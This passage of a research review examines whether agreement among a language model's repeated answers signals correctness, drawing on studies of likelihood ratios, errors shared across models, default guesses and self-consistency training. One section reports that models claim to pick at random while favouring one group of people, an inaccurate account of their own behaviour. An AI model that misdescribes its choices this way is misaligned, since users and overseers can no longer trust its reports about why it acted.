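Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected. Each participant drew 50 samples per question from two of three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, or from one size with two kinds of prompt. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. For each set of 50 samples, called an entry, Ding compared the majority share with whether the most common answer was right.

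The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive for every combination of model, prompt and question set, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. On AIME, the correlation was at least 0.47 for every model except the full-sized GPT-4.1, which scored 0.31. On GPQA, it never exceeded 0.38. GPT-4.1 had the highest average agreement on GPQA, at 89%, and the lowest correlation. It reached 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA entries, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those.

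GPT-4.1's majority answer was right in 48% of all its GPQA entries and in 52% of those with high agreement. Seeing high agreement should therefore have raised anyone's confidence in an answer by only four points. The likelihood ratio expresses the value of this evidence separately from the accuracy the model started with:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{high agreement} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{high agreement} \mid \text{wrong})} = \frac{\text{odds of being right, given high agreement}}{\text{odds of being right overall}}$$

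GPT-4.1 was right on 52% of the entries where its agreement reached 80%, compared with 48% of all entries, so the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with high agreement as overall. It reached 80% agreement on about 83% of the entries it got right and 71% of those it got wrong.

Agreement predicted a correct answer better for GPT-4.1-mini when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Its accuracy was 58% overall and 72% with high agreement, so the odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times higher with high agreement than overall. Someone who thought an answer was 50% likely to be right could raise that estimate to about 65% after seeing high agreement from this model, but only to 54% for the full GPT-4.1.

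Low agreement was stronger evidence that an answer was wrong than high agreement was that it was right. When agreement among GPT-4.1's guesses was below 80%, its most common answer was right only about 35% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 0.57.

These ratios are rough. Ding's 95% interval for the 48% error rate runs from 40% to 56%, which would put GPT-4.1's ratio between about 0.9 and 1.6 if its overall accuracy were exactly 48%. The participants also wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used, so Ding reran 48 GPQA questions with recorded versions. GPT-4.1's answers again showed more agreement than GPT-4.1-mini's (89% against 82%), and both models were right 48% of the time.

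GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced it. A smaller check on newer Claude models used ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least eight of the ten samples on 88% of the questions, and that answer was wrong 36% of the time. For the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers with this much agreement were wrong only 20% of the time.

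Even weak agreement helped decide when to stop sampling. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stopped once the answers had settled needed 60% fewer samples without making more errors.

### Positions and lucky guesses

Some of the agreement on GPQA reflected an option's position rather than its content. Ding had two models answer 48 questions 50 times each, first with the options in their original order and then in two random orders. GPT-4.1-mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the order changed, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. A model can therefore choose option C in nearly every sample, and seem certain, without strongly favouring its content. A question that asks for a year has no lettered options, so this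 bias would not affect the treaty guesses.

Multiple-choice questions also limit how informative agreement can be, because a lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one. Althoubi calculates the limit for a model that knows some answers and guesses at random on the rest. If $a$ is its accuracy and $K$ is the share of answers it knows, estimated with the correction for chance used earlier, the highest possible AUROC is

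$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{K}{a}\right)$$

Google's Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of its GPQA answers right, where chance would give 25%. This suggests that it knew only 18% of the answers and that more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses. The highest AUROC it could have reached was 0.735, so its score of 0.605 is better than it looks.

Agreement predicted correct answers much better on open-ended mathematics. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem from two sizes of Qwen3, with its reasoning mode on and off. On competition problems from the MATH set, agreement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96. On four other sets, two of them multiple-choice, the averages were between 0.81 and 0.89. With reasoning on, agreement was slightly less informative, and two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match.

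### The same agreement, different odds

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance exam questions. Despite the title, the models were not judging other models. Instead of just resampling, the researchers changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, and checked whether the answer stayed the same.

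The models were right in 91.3% of cases overall and in 94.2% of those with a consistency score of at least 0.8, so selecting consistent answers cut the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. The consistent group still contained 60% of all errors, as Zhang and colleagues emphasise, but it would have contained about 90% if consistency had been uninformative, because it contained 90% of all cases.

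They also report that the result barely depends on the consistency threshold. For multiple-choice questions, this is partly due to the scoring. Each set usually has four answers and scores 1 if all four match but 0.59 if one differs, so moving the threshold between 0.6 and 1 cannot reclassify any four-answer set.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested smaller models on questions about financial reports and counted an answer as confident only if all eight resamples agreed. Qwen3-8B was unanimous on 82% of its answers, and 19% of all its answers were unanimous but wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 36% and 5%. Llama was less accurate overall, but its unanimous answers were right more often than Qwen's.

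The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the figures in these studies.

| Study and model | High agreement | Right overall | Right with high agreement | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, GPT-4.1 | at least 80% of 50 samples | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |
| Ding, GPT-4.1-mini, step by step | at least 80% of 50 samples | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| Ding, Claude Opus 4.7 | at least 80% of 10 samples | 58% | 64% | 1.3 |
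| Ding, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | at least 80% of 10 samples | 63% | 80% | 2.3 |
| Bahuguna, Qwen2.5-7B | at least 75% of 64 samples | 37% | 53% | 1.9 |
| Bahuguna, Llama-3-8B | at least 75% of 64 samples | 31% | 29% | 0.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, two models | score of at least 0.8 across variants | 91% | 94% | 1.5 |
| *Confidently Wrong*, Qwen3-8B | 8 of 8 samples | 70% | 77% | 1.4 |
| *Confidently Wrong*, Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 8 samples | 60% | 86% | about 4 |

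The questions, thresholds and sampling settings differ between rows, so the table does not rank the models. Some rows also rest on little data. Llama-3-8B reached high agreement on only 35 GPQA questions and got ten of them right, a sample too small to show that answers with high agreement were less likely to be correct. Still, high agreement best predicted a correct answer for a model that seldom reached it, and was of little use for GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, which reached it on most questions. To interpret 17 matching guesses, a user therefore needs to know how often the same model is equally consistent when it is wrong.

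### Errors that resampling cannot reveal

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives it as its most likely reply and again in all 15 further samples, ignoring differences in wording. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, so some of these errors would probably have varied at a temperature of 1.

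They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Resampling therefore exposes a smaller share of larger models' mistakes.

A consistent answer can still become more trustworthy as models improve. Suppose consistent wrong answers stay at 5% of all questions while consistent right answers rise from 50% to 80%. The chance that a consistent answer is right then rises from 91% to 94%.

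Tan and colleagues also tested methods of detecting errors. One was semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, it had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. Much of this drop follows from how the researchers defined self-consistent errors. They selected these errors for having no variation, so correct answers could have equally low entropy, but hardly lower.

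Methods that do not compare samples also did worse on self-consistent errors. The AUROC of the model's token probabilities fell from 0.82 to 0.63, and that of a probe trained on labelled answers fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so these errors resembled right answers in other ways too. Adding a second probe, which read another model's internal activity as that model processed the same answer, raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to 0.87.

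### Whether a second model repeats the mistake

If different models made unrelated mistakes, a user could check the guess of 1987 by asking another model. Tan and colleagues found some support for this approach. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

Ding found much more overlap between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 questions. The figures were 10 of 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.7. Chance would have produced matches on 27% to 38% of these questions, given how often each model chose each letter. The matches exceeded chance by a statistically clear margin for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus.

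These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they use different denominators. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues counted all of one model's errors, including questions that the second model answered correctly, which lowered the overlap. If GPT-4.1 missed about 24 of the 46 questions, as its overall accuracy suggests, the Claude models repeated its mistake on roughly 25% to 42% of those 24. Tan and colleagues also required the second model to make the same error consistently, and their open-ended questions allowed many wrong answers, whereas a GPQA question has only three.

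A larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), supports the view that models share mistakes. It compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for models having the same developer. The low figure from Tan and colleagues may therefore not hold for today's best models.

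Zhang and colleagues found that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong in 159 of 4,264 cases, about 3.5 times the number expected if the two models failed independently. Part of that excess may exist only because some questions are hard for every model. The researchers counted each question once for every type of change they made to it, so one question could account for up to ten cases.

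Shared mistakes limit how accurate a vote among models can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. This comparison slightly favors the single model, since finding the best one required an answer key. Still, because models share mistakes, a second model that also answers 1987 would add less support than an independent source would.

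### From answered questions to hedged ones

Most of this evidence concerns questions that models were willing to answer. SimpleQA comes closest to the treaty case because its repeated prompt asked for a best guess. But when Wei and colleagues ran the ordinary test, o1-preview left only 9.2% of questions unanswered and GPT-4o only 1.0%, so questions the models would have declined can't have affected the results much. Wei and colleagues did not report those questions separately, and the multiple-choice studies did not identify which questions a model would have declined.

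Declined questions are usually harder for the model, so the calculation has to start from its accuracy on those questions. The version of Qwen3-8B that Park and colleagues trained got about 11% of its forced guesses right. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 would raise that to 13%, a ratio of 1.9 to 19%, and a ratio of 4 to about 33%, so a concentrated guess would probably be wrong even in the most informative case in the table. GPT-4o had known or correctly guessed roughly 60% of the multiple-choice answers it later declined to give, so a ratio of 1.9 would raise its chance of being right to 74%.

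The ratio may also differ for hedged questions. If a line in the prompt causes a model to decline almost at random, the questions it declines will resemble those it answers, and the ratio should be similar. But if a model usually declines when its answers vary, whatever made it decline a question despite consistent guesses may be a separate reason to doubt the answer.

Training a model to say "I don't know" can make agreement a sign that its guess is wrong. Kang and colleagues chose questions for this training by how often a model's sampled answers were wrong, so they would never choose a question whose sampled answers were all correct. If a model learned to decline exactly the chosen questions and still favored the same answers as before, its unanimous guesses on declined questions would always be wrong.

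*DECK* (2026), which classifies false answers by their consistency and token probability, describes two more ways agreement can mislead. If a model gives the same hedge in every sample, a program that measures only agreement will treat the hedge as a confident answer. A model may also keep inventing the same answer to a question that has none. If the two countries never signed a fishing treaty, the model could still name 1987 in 17 of 20 forced guesses.

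## When do guesses converge without knowledge, or scatter despite it?

Twenty guesses will agree whenever one answer is much more probable than the rest. This may be because the model knows the date of the treaty, but it may also have learned a wrong date, or give the same year for any treaty it knows little about. A model that knows the date can still give varied answers, for instance if the question can be read in more than one way.

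### Learned errors and default answers

If a widely copied web page misdates the treaty to 1987, a model trained on many copies of that page may repeat the mistake in every conversation. The guess is wrong, but it depends on something the model learned about this treaty. A model that has learned nothing about the treaty may instead give a default answer, a year typical of fishing treaties, which it would also give for many other treaties. Resampling a single question cannot distinguish these two cases.

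A model can fall back on a famous name when it doesn't know the answer. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) compared ChatGPT's wrong answers with the right ones and found that the wrong ones tended to be better known, or more closely associated with the subject of the question. For example, a model asked who directed an obscure film might name a more famous director, which requires no information about the film, or the film's producer, which requires some. On one of three question sets, the same names kept coming up for different questions, and only 13% of the wrong answers were distinct. The share was 79% and 82% on the other two sets, so the low figure may partly reflect a small pool of possible answers.

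In multiple-choice questions whose right answer was "None of the above", models chose that option only 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time, according to *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026). The models' accuracy fell from 45% when they chose an obscure name to 3% when they chose a famous one. The size of that fall depends on how often the researchers made the famous name a wrong option, but the models' confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whichever kind of name they chose.

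But fame does not explain every error. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of questions. If models had simply chosen the more famous name, that share would have been higher among the questions they got wrong. Among the cases the researchers classed as hallucinations, it was lower, at 45% to 57% depending on the model and its settings. A default should matter most when a model's answers about each scientist separately do not settle the choice. In several settings, the model chose the more famous scientist in less than half of those cases.

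### Favourite random numbers

Asking a model for a random number reveals its default answers, because no number is correct and so knowledge cannot explain why it favors one. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o each such request 200 times at a temperature of 1. It picked 42 in 78% of replies when the range was 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% when the range was 1 to 10. When asked to flip a coin, it answered heads 85% of the time. When the researchers told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of replies.

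People also favour certain numbers, though less strongly than models do. Across four surveys cited in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026), 28% of 1,770 people asked to name a digit chose 7. Coronado-Blázquez found in *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) that the numbers models choose from small ranges resemble those people choose.

Ansari computed the probability of each number exactly instead of sampling. For a number $n$ that the model can write as any of several token sequences $v$, the calculation is

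$$P(n) = \sum_{v} \Big[\prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{prompt}, v_{<i})\Big] \times P(\text{stop} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

The last factor is the probability that the model stops after writing the number. Without it, the probability of "1" would also include the probability of "17".

In each of 15 pairs, Ansari compared a base model, which has learned only to continue text, with a version that developers had further trained to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version spread its probability less evenly in all 15 pairs. When Gemma 3 4B chose a number from 1 to 30, making the distribution even would have required moving about 14% of the base model's probability and 97% of the tuned version's. The tuned model gave 17 a probability of 1.000 when the software started the reply with "Answer:".

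These figures are for the neutral sampling settings that Keeling and Street recommend. Even with those settings, a model asked twenty times would almost certainly answer 17 every time, although there is no reason to prefer that number. Neutral settings prevent the software from concentrating the guesses further, but they do not ensure that the concentration reflects knowledge.

The tuned models also avoided round numbers. Base models gave multiples of 10 roughly the share of probability they would get if every number were equally likely, but tuned models gave them at most 12% of that share. If this habit extends to years, which Ansari did not test, a model guessing a treaty's date in the 1980s might prefer 1987 to 1980 only because 1980 is a round number. Defaults also vary between models. For ranges above 10, no single number was the favourite in more than 42% of the tuned models' tests.

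### Training that narrows answers

Jang and colleagues found that answers became more concentrated with each stage of the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They asked OLMo-2, whose developers have released a version from every stage, to draw answers from stated distributions, such as A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. The average distance from the stated distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.24 for the base model. It rose to 0.32 after fine-tuning on example replies, 0.41 after training on preferences between replies, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. None of these stages directly rewards agreement between answers, though some training methods do.

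More training does not always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with much more pretraining, largely on code, was slightly closer to the targets than its base model (0.17 against 0.20). The version trained to follow instructions was much further away, at 0.54.

This narrowing makes the majority share a poor measure of how strongly a model favours an answer. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability, it chose A in all 200 replies. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. The prompt supplied those numbers, so the result does not show that a model with 70% confidence in a fact would state that fact every time.

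Even twenty identical guesses could come from modest confidence, because a model trained to give correct answers should learn to repeat its best guess when forced to answer. Suppose its information makes 1987 60% likely and 1986 40% likely. Always answering 1987 would be right 60% of the time, while giving each year in proportion to its probability would be right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

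### The same model with and without reasoning

Writing out reasoning before answering can also make errors more alike. Althoubi tested this effect with Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off without changing the model's parameters. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one would not isolate the effect, because the two usually differ in their training as well. Althoubi collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks, eight per problem. Half came from two sizes of Qwen3 and half from four other models.

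The main measure was the collision index, which here is the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem match. Turning reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (competition problems) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
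| AMC (competition problems) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would show an increase by chance about one time in 1,000. But the comparisons come from just two models, so Althoubi puts more weight on both models showing the effect on every benchmark. A fixed preference for one option position cannot explain the effect, because both modes used the same parameters and prompts.

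Differences in accuracy could distort the comparison, because the index can be computed only for problems with at least two wrong answers, and the model made fewer errors with reasoning on. On MATH-500, the 8B model had 117 such problems with reasoning off but only 25 with it on, and those 25 may have been unusually misleading. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems that produced at least two wrong answers in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 without this restriction. Only three of the nine increases were statistically clear on their own.

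This control does not show that reasoning makes any wrong answer more likely. Suppose that, without reasoning, eight samples contain two right answers, three copies of one wrong answer, and three other wrong answers that each appear once. The collision index is 0.2. If reasoning corrects the three answers that appear once and changes nothing else, the remaining wrong answers all match and the index rises to 1, even though the model gives the repeated wrong answer as often as before. Reasoning might therefore remove careless mistakes and leave repeated ones, which would fit the finding by Tan and colleagues that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones.

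Majority voting lost little of its usefulness overall, even though wrong answers matched more often, which should make voting less useful. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average, and voting can rarely change the result on the other problems. On MATH-500, a vote among eight samples raised accuracy by 1.1 points in the four models that reasoned and by 3.5 points in the four that did not. An earlier version of the paper treated this threefold difference as a drawback of reasoning. Althoubi withdrew that claim because the reasoning models had fewer errors left to correct, and voting fixed about a quarter of the remaining errors in both groups.

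Althoubi also withdrew a measure based on how often all eight samples were wrong, because it likewise depended on accuracy. The replacement measure covers only problems on which a minority of samples were right. Voting still produced the right answer on 9.8% of these with reasoning and 14.4% without. The difference is in the expected direction but too uncertain to confirm that reasoning makes voting less effective on these problems.

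### Choices that models describe as random

Models sometimes say they have no basis for a choice and then choose consistently. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) observed this in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* while testing ten open models for social bias. Each question offered two options without enough information to decide between them, such as whether a school should hire Mary or James to teach mathematics. In some question sets, the models chose which of two groups should receive an opportunity or was more likely to have written a toxic sentence. In others, they chose which of two sentences described something more unusual, with one sentence matching a stereotype and the other reversing it. The researchers presented each question with the options in both orders, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and drew 25 samples for each order.

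In some replies, the models wrote that they were choosing at random. The researchers found these replies by keyword search and kept the cases where a model claimed randomness for both orders of a question's two options. They then measured how often the model chose the same content both times. Truly random choices would match 50% of the time. A model that always chose the option labelled A would never match, and one that always chose the same group would match every time.

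For gender, testing ten models on five question sets gave 50 match rates. Forty-five were above 55% and five were below 45%, so none was close to the 50% expected from random choice. A model that chose one group in 85% of its replies to every question, as the treaty model chooses 1987, would match about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), and many of the rates were higher than that. On the toxic sentences, nine of the ten models matched at least 80% of the time.

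The keyword search could have misread some replies, such as one that mentioned randomness only to reject it, and Marcuzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is brittle. A match also does not always indicate social bias. When the options are two sentences, a model may consistently choose one because it really is more unusual. The evidence of bias is stronger when the options are two groups of people.

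A second experiment avoided the keywords by telling the models to answer randomly, and measured the gap between the two groups' shares of the choices. On the questions about opportunities, Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 72 points in favour of women, meaning it chose them about 86% of the time. The gap was only 11 points for gpt-oss-120B and 5 points in the other direction for Qwen3.6-35B, so the researchers' conclusion that most models respond far from randomly is too sweeping for some newer models. However, a small gap does not prove that a model chose randomly. A model that always chose option A would have a gap of zero, because each group appears in that position half the time.

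The models generally favoured women for opportunities but attributed toxic sentences to men, so their choice depended on what the question was about, not just on a preference for one word. That pattern fits associations learned in training, and the researchers interpret it as bias.

Llama 3.1 70B's gap on opportunities also depended on the format of the question. The gap was 77 points when the model was asked to compare the groups and give its reasoning, 24 when it was asked to compare them without giving its reasoning, and about zero when it had to answer yes or no about each group separately. A forced choice may therefore bring out a preference that has little effect on the model's other answers.

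Llama 3.1 70B chose "Prefer not to answer" on 92% of the opportunity questions when that option was available. Like the treaty model, it usually declined when it could and leaned strongly to one side when it could not. But here nothing in the question favoured either candidate, so declining was the right response and the consistent forced choices did not reveal a withheld answer.

A model that claims to choose randomly and then keeps choosing the same group is wrong about its own behaviour, but it is not necessarily lying. GPT-4o could not produce a fair coin flip when Jang and colleagues asked for one, and nothing in these experiments shows that the models could detect their own preferences. "I don't know" could be wrong in the same way if a model has a strong preference that it cannot report.

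### Wrong answers compared with chance

Agreement on a wrong answer might seem to require a special explanation, such as some influence that pulls all the samples together. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of it a simple preference could produce. They reanalysed the GPT-4.1 answers that Ding had collected in runs of 50 samples per question. For each run with a wrong majority answer, they used other runs of the same question to estimate how often the model was right and how often it gave each wrong answer. They then simulated new runs by drawing answers independently at those rates, and kept the ones whose majority answer was wrong. Their measure of how much the preference explains amounts to

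$$\phi = \frac{\text{average majority share in simulated wrong runs}}{\text{average majority share in observed wrong runs}}$$

When the simulation spread wrong answers evenly over the alternatives, it reproduced only 34% to 55% of the observed agreement. When it used a separate preference among the wrong answers for each question, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME.

A single set of preferences for all questions did much worse, reproducing about 16% of the full-sized GPT-4.1's agreement on AIME, compared with 69% for a separate set for each question. GPT-4.1's most common wrong answer therefore tended to differ between problems rather than being the same number each time, which suggests that something in each problem led to it.

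The researchers also sampled five open models under a single procedure. In all ten combinations of model and question set, the simulation with separate preferences reproduced 100% to 106% of the agreement. This result was close to guaranteed because separate replies to the same prompt, at the same settings, are independent draws from one distribution, as the simulation assumes. The excess over 100% comes from estimating each preference from only three other runs.

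The shortfall for GPT-4.1 may also have an ordinary cause, which is that Ding's participants wrote their own prompts. GPT-4.1 may have favoured one wrong answer under one person's wording and another under someone else's. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues let preferences vary between runs, their simulation more than accounted for the shortfall on AIME. They caution that they cannot separate differences between models from differences in how the samples were collected. If wording is the cause, seventeen guesses of 1987 from one prompt may show only what the model favours under that prompt.

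### Whether a default guess is a belief

Under the operational definition, a default guess counts as a belief because the model favours it. Using the word this way makes sense because a default can be very stable and it predicts what the model will do. If software that relies on the model needs a year for the treaty, it will receive 1987 and act on it, whether or not the model learned anything about the treaty.

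The argument against counting a repeated guess as a belief is that beliefs normally depend on evidence about their subject. Someone who picks 7 when asked for a digit does not believe that 7 is the right one. A model that dates every obscure treaty to 1987 would give the same date for a treaty signed in 1962, so its guess contains no information about the treaty in question. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models often recognised that a made-up concept was not real when asked directly, but still described its other attributes as if it existed. It would be odd to say that such a model believes its description.

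Many defaults fall between these cases. If most fishing treaties in the training text date from the late 1980s, 1987 is a reasonable guess based on evidence about fishing treaties in general. The model could then be said to believe that such treaties usually date from around 1987 without any belief about when these two countries signed theirs. A person in the same position could honestly say "I don't know" and still name 1987 whenever pressed for a guess. The evidence behind a guess therefore matters more than its stability when judging whether a hedge was accurate.

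### Answers a model recognises but does not give

Varied or wrong guesses do not prove that a model lacks the answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues defined knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers, instead of by which one it produces. For each question, they formed every pair of one correct answer $a$ and one incorrect answer $\tilde a$, and calculated the share in which the correct answer had the higher score $S$:

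$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\big[S(a) > S(\tilde a)\big]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs. The score can come from the model's visible output, such as the probability that it writes the answer, or from a probe that reads its internal activity. If the probe ranks answers better than any score based on the output, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

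They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, sampling 1,000 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. The probe's ranking score was on average 40% higher than the best output-based score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was right. The researchers then added the right answer to the list, and on 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

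In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company made the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. The probe still ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second. A model can therefore have hidden knowledge of the right answer even when it keeps repeating a wrong one, not only when its guesses scatter.

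How much knowledge we can credit the model with depends on how far we trust the probe. The researchers trained it on labelled answers to other questions, so it could have learned general signs of a plausible answer, such as sharing a word with the question, as "Volvo Buses" does. It also gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, making that answer slightly more likely wrong than right. In the operational sense of belief, Gemma believed the answer was BMW. Hidden knowledge of this kind would not help a user who sees only the replies.

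Asking a model to judge an answer can sometimes reveal more than asking it to produce one. When the researchers showed the models a candidate answer and asked whether it was true, the resulting scores ranked answers better than the probability of generating them did. A model may therefore recognise a correct year that it rarely gives as an answer.

### Questions with several right answers

A model can know everything relevant to a question and still give varied answers because the question is unclear. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separate uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about the answer once the meaning is clear. If $d$ is one possible meaning of question $q$, the probability of answer $a$ is

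$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q)$$

Suppose the two countries signed fishing treaties in 1979 and 1987, and the model knows both dates. If 60% of the time it takes the question to mean the later treaty, its guesses will split 60–40 between 1987 and 1979. The entropy is 0.67 nats, almost as high as for an even split, although every answer is correct for one of the treaties.

This situation is common. Cole and colleagues cite an earlier finding that more than half the questions in one widely used set, drawn from real searches, were underspecified. For example, the answer to "Where does the new Fallout game take place?" changes whenever a new game comes out. Cole and colleagues had PaLM, a Google model from 2022, state its interpretation of an ambiguous question before answering, so that they could trace different answers to different readings.

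The models were poor at detecting the ambiguity. The best method classified 58% of questions correctly, while calling every question ambiguous would have been right 53% of the time. Guesses also scatter on unambiguous questions that ask for one example from a larger set, such as a species that the treaty covers. Naming twenty different correct species in twenty guesses would be evidence of extensive knowledge, but the majority share would be 5%.

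### Precision and counting

Guesses can also look scattered because the question asks for more detail than the model knows. Suppose a model knows that two countries signed a treaty in June 1987, but not on which day. If a user asks for the exact date twenty times, the guesses might be spread across the month. The most common date might appear only twice, a share of 10%, even though all twenty guesses agree on the year. Comparing the guesses by year, month and day shows how much of the date the model knows, whereas a single score for the full date would suggest that it knows none of it.

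Countries often sign a treaty in one year and bring it into force in another. A model that has learned both dates might alternate between them if the question is only when the treaty "was made". Grouping answers by meaning would correctly separate the two years, but the disagreement would come from the question's ambiguity.

Sometimes answers look scattered only because of how they are counted. Althoubi found that one model seemed to give 20 different answers on a test with four options, because some replies contained a calculated value instead of an option letter. After Althoubi excluded replies that matched no option, exactly four answers remained. Cole and colleagues compared answers by exact match, ignoring only capitalization and punctuation. They briefly tried more flexible matching, but it did not meaningfully improve calibration on their questions.

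Automatic judges can make the opposite mistake and treat different answers as equivalent, which would make a model look more consistent than it is. Under the strictest measure in *Inside-Out*, a model fully knows a fact only if it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, so a single mislabelled answer can change whether the model appears to fully know the fact.

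## What happens to the signal when models are trained to agree with themselves?

Some training methods directly reward a model for repeatedly giving the same answer. Developers use them because ordinary reinforcement learning needs a correct answer to every training question, and those answers are expensive to collect or, for the hardest questions, unavailable. These methods can make a model much more accurate, but they also increase agreement on questions the model gets wrong, which makes its consistent guesses weaker evidence.

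### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method, test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The model writes 64 replies to each question, and a program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one. Replies that match it earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The training algorithm then uses 32 of the replies to adjust the model's parameters so that rewarded replies become more likely. The updated model writes new replies, and the cycle repeats.

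This training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Such gains may come partly from learning to finish an answer in the expected form. Before training, a smaller model in the same family did worse on the easiest MATH-500 problems (25.9%) than on the middle ones (36.3%), which suggests that difficulty was not its main obstacle. Training shortened its replies to the easiest problems from about 2,300 tokens to 600, with a limit of 3,072, and raised its accuracy on them to 71.2%.

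The rewards can be mostly right even when the vote is wrong. Suppose 11 of 64 replies give the leading wrong answer, 5 give the right answer, and 48 give various other wrong answers. The program wrongly rewards the 11 and wrongly gives the 5 nothing, but it correctly gives the other 48 nothing. On AIME 2024, the vote was initially right on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. This depends on the wrong answers being varied. If training leads the model to give the same wrong answer in 60 of the 64 replies, at least 60 rewards will be wrong.

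Other methods reward certainty without holding a vote. One common reward is the negative of the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

$$r = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} H_t$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the reply and $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$. The EMPO method instead groups replies by meaning and gives each reply a reward equal to its group's share of the samples. The average reward is the sum of the squared shares, which is essentially the collision index. EMPO thus trains a model to score well on the same kind of measure that researchers use to detect uncertainty.

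### Agreement without evidence

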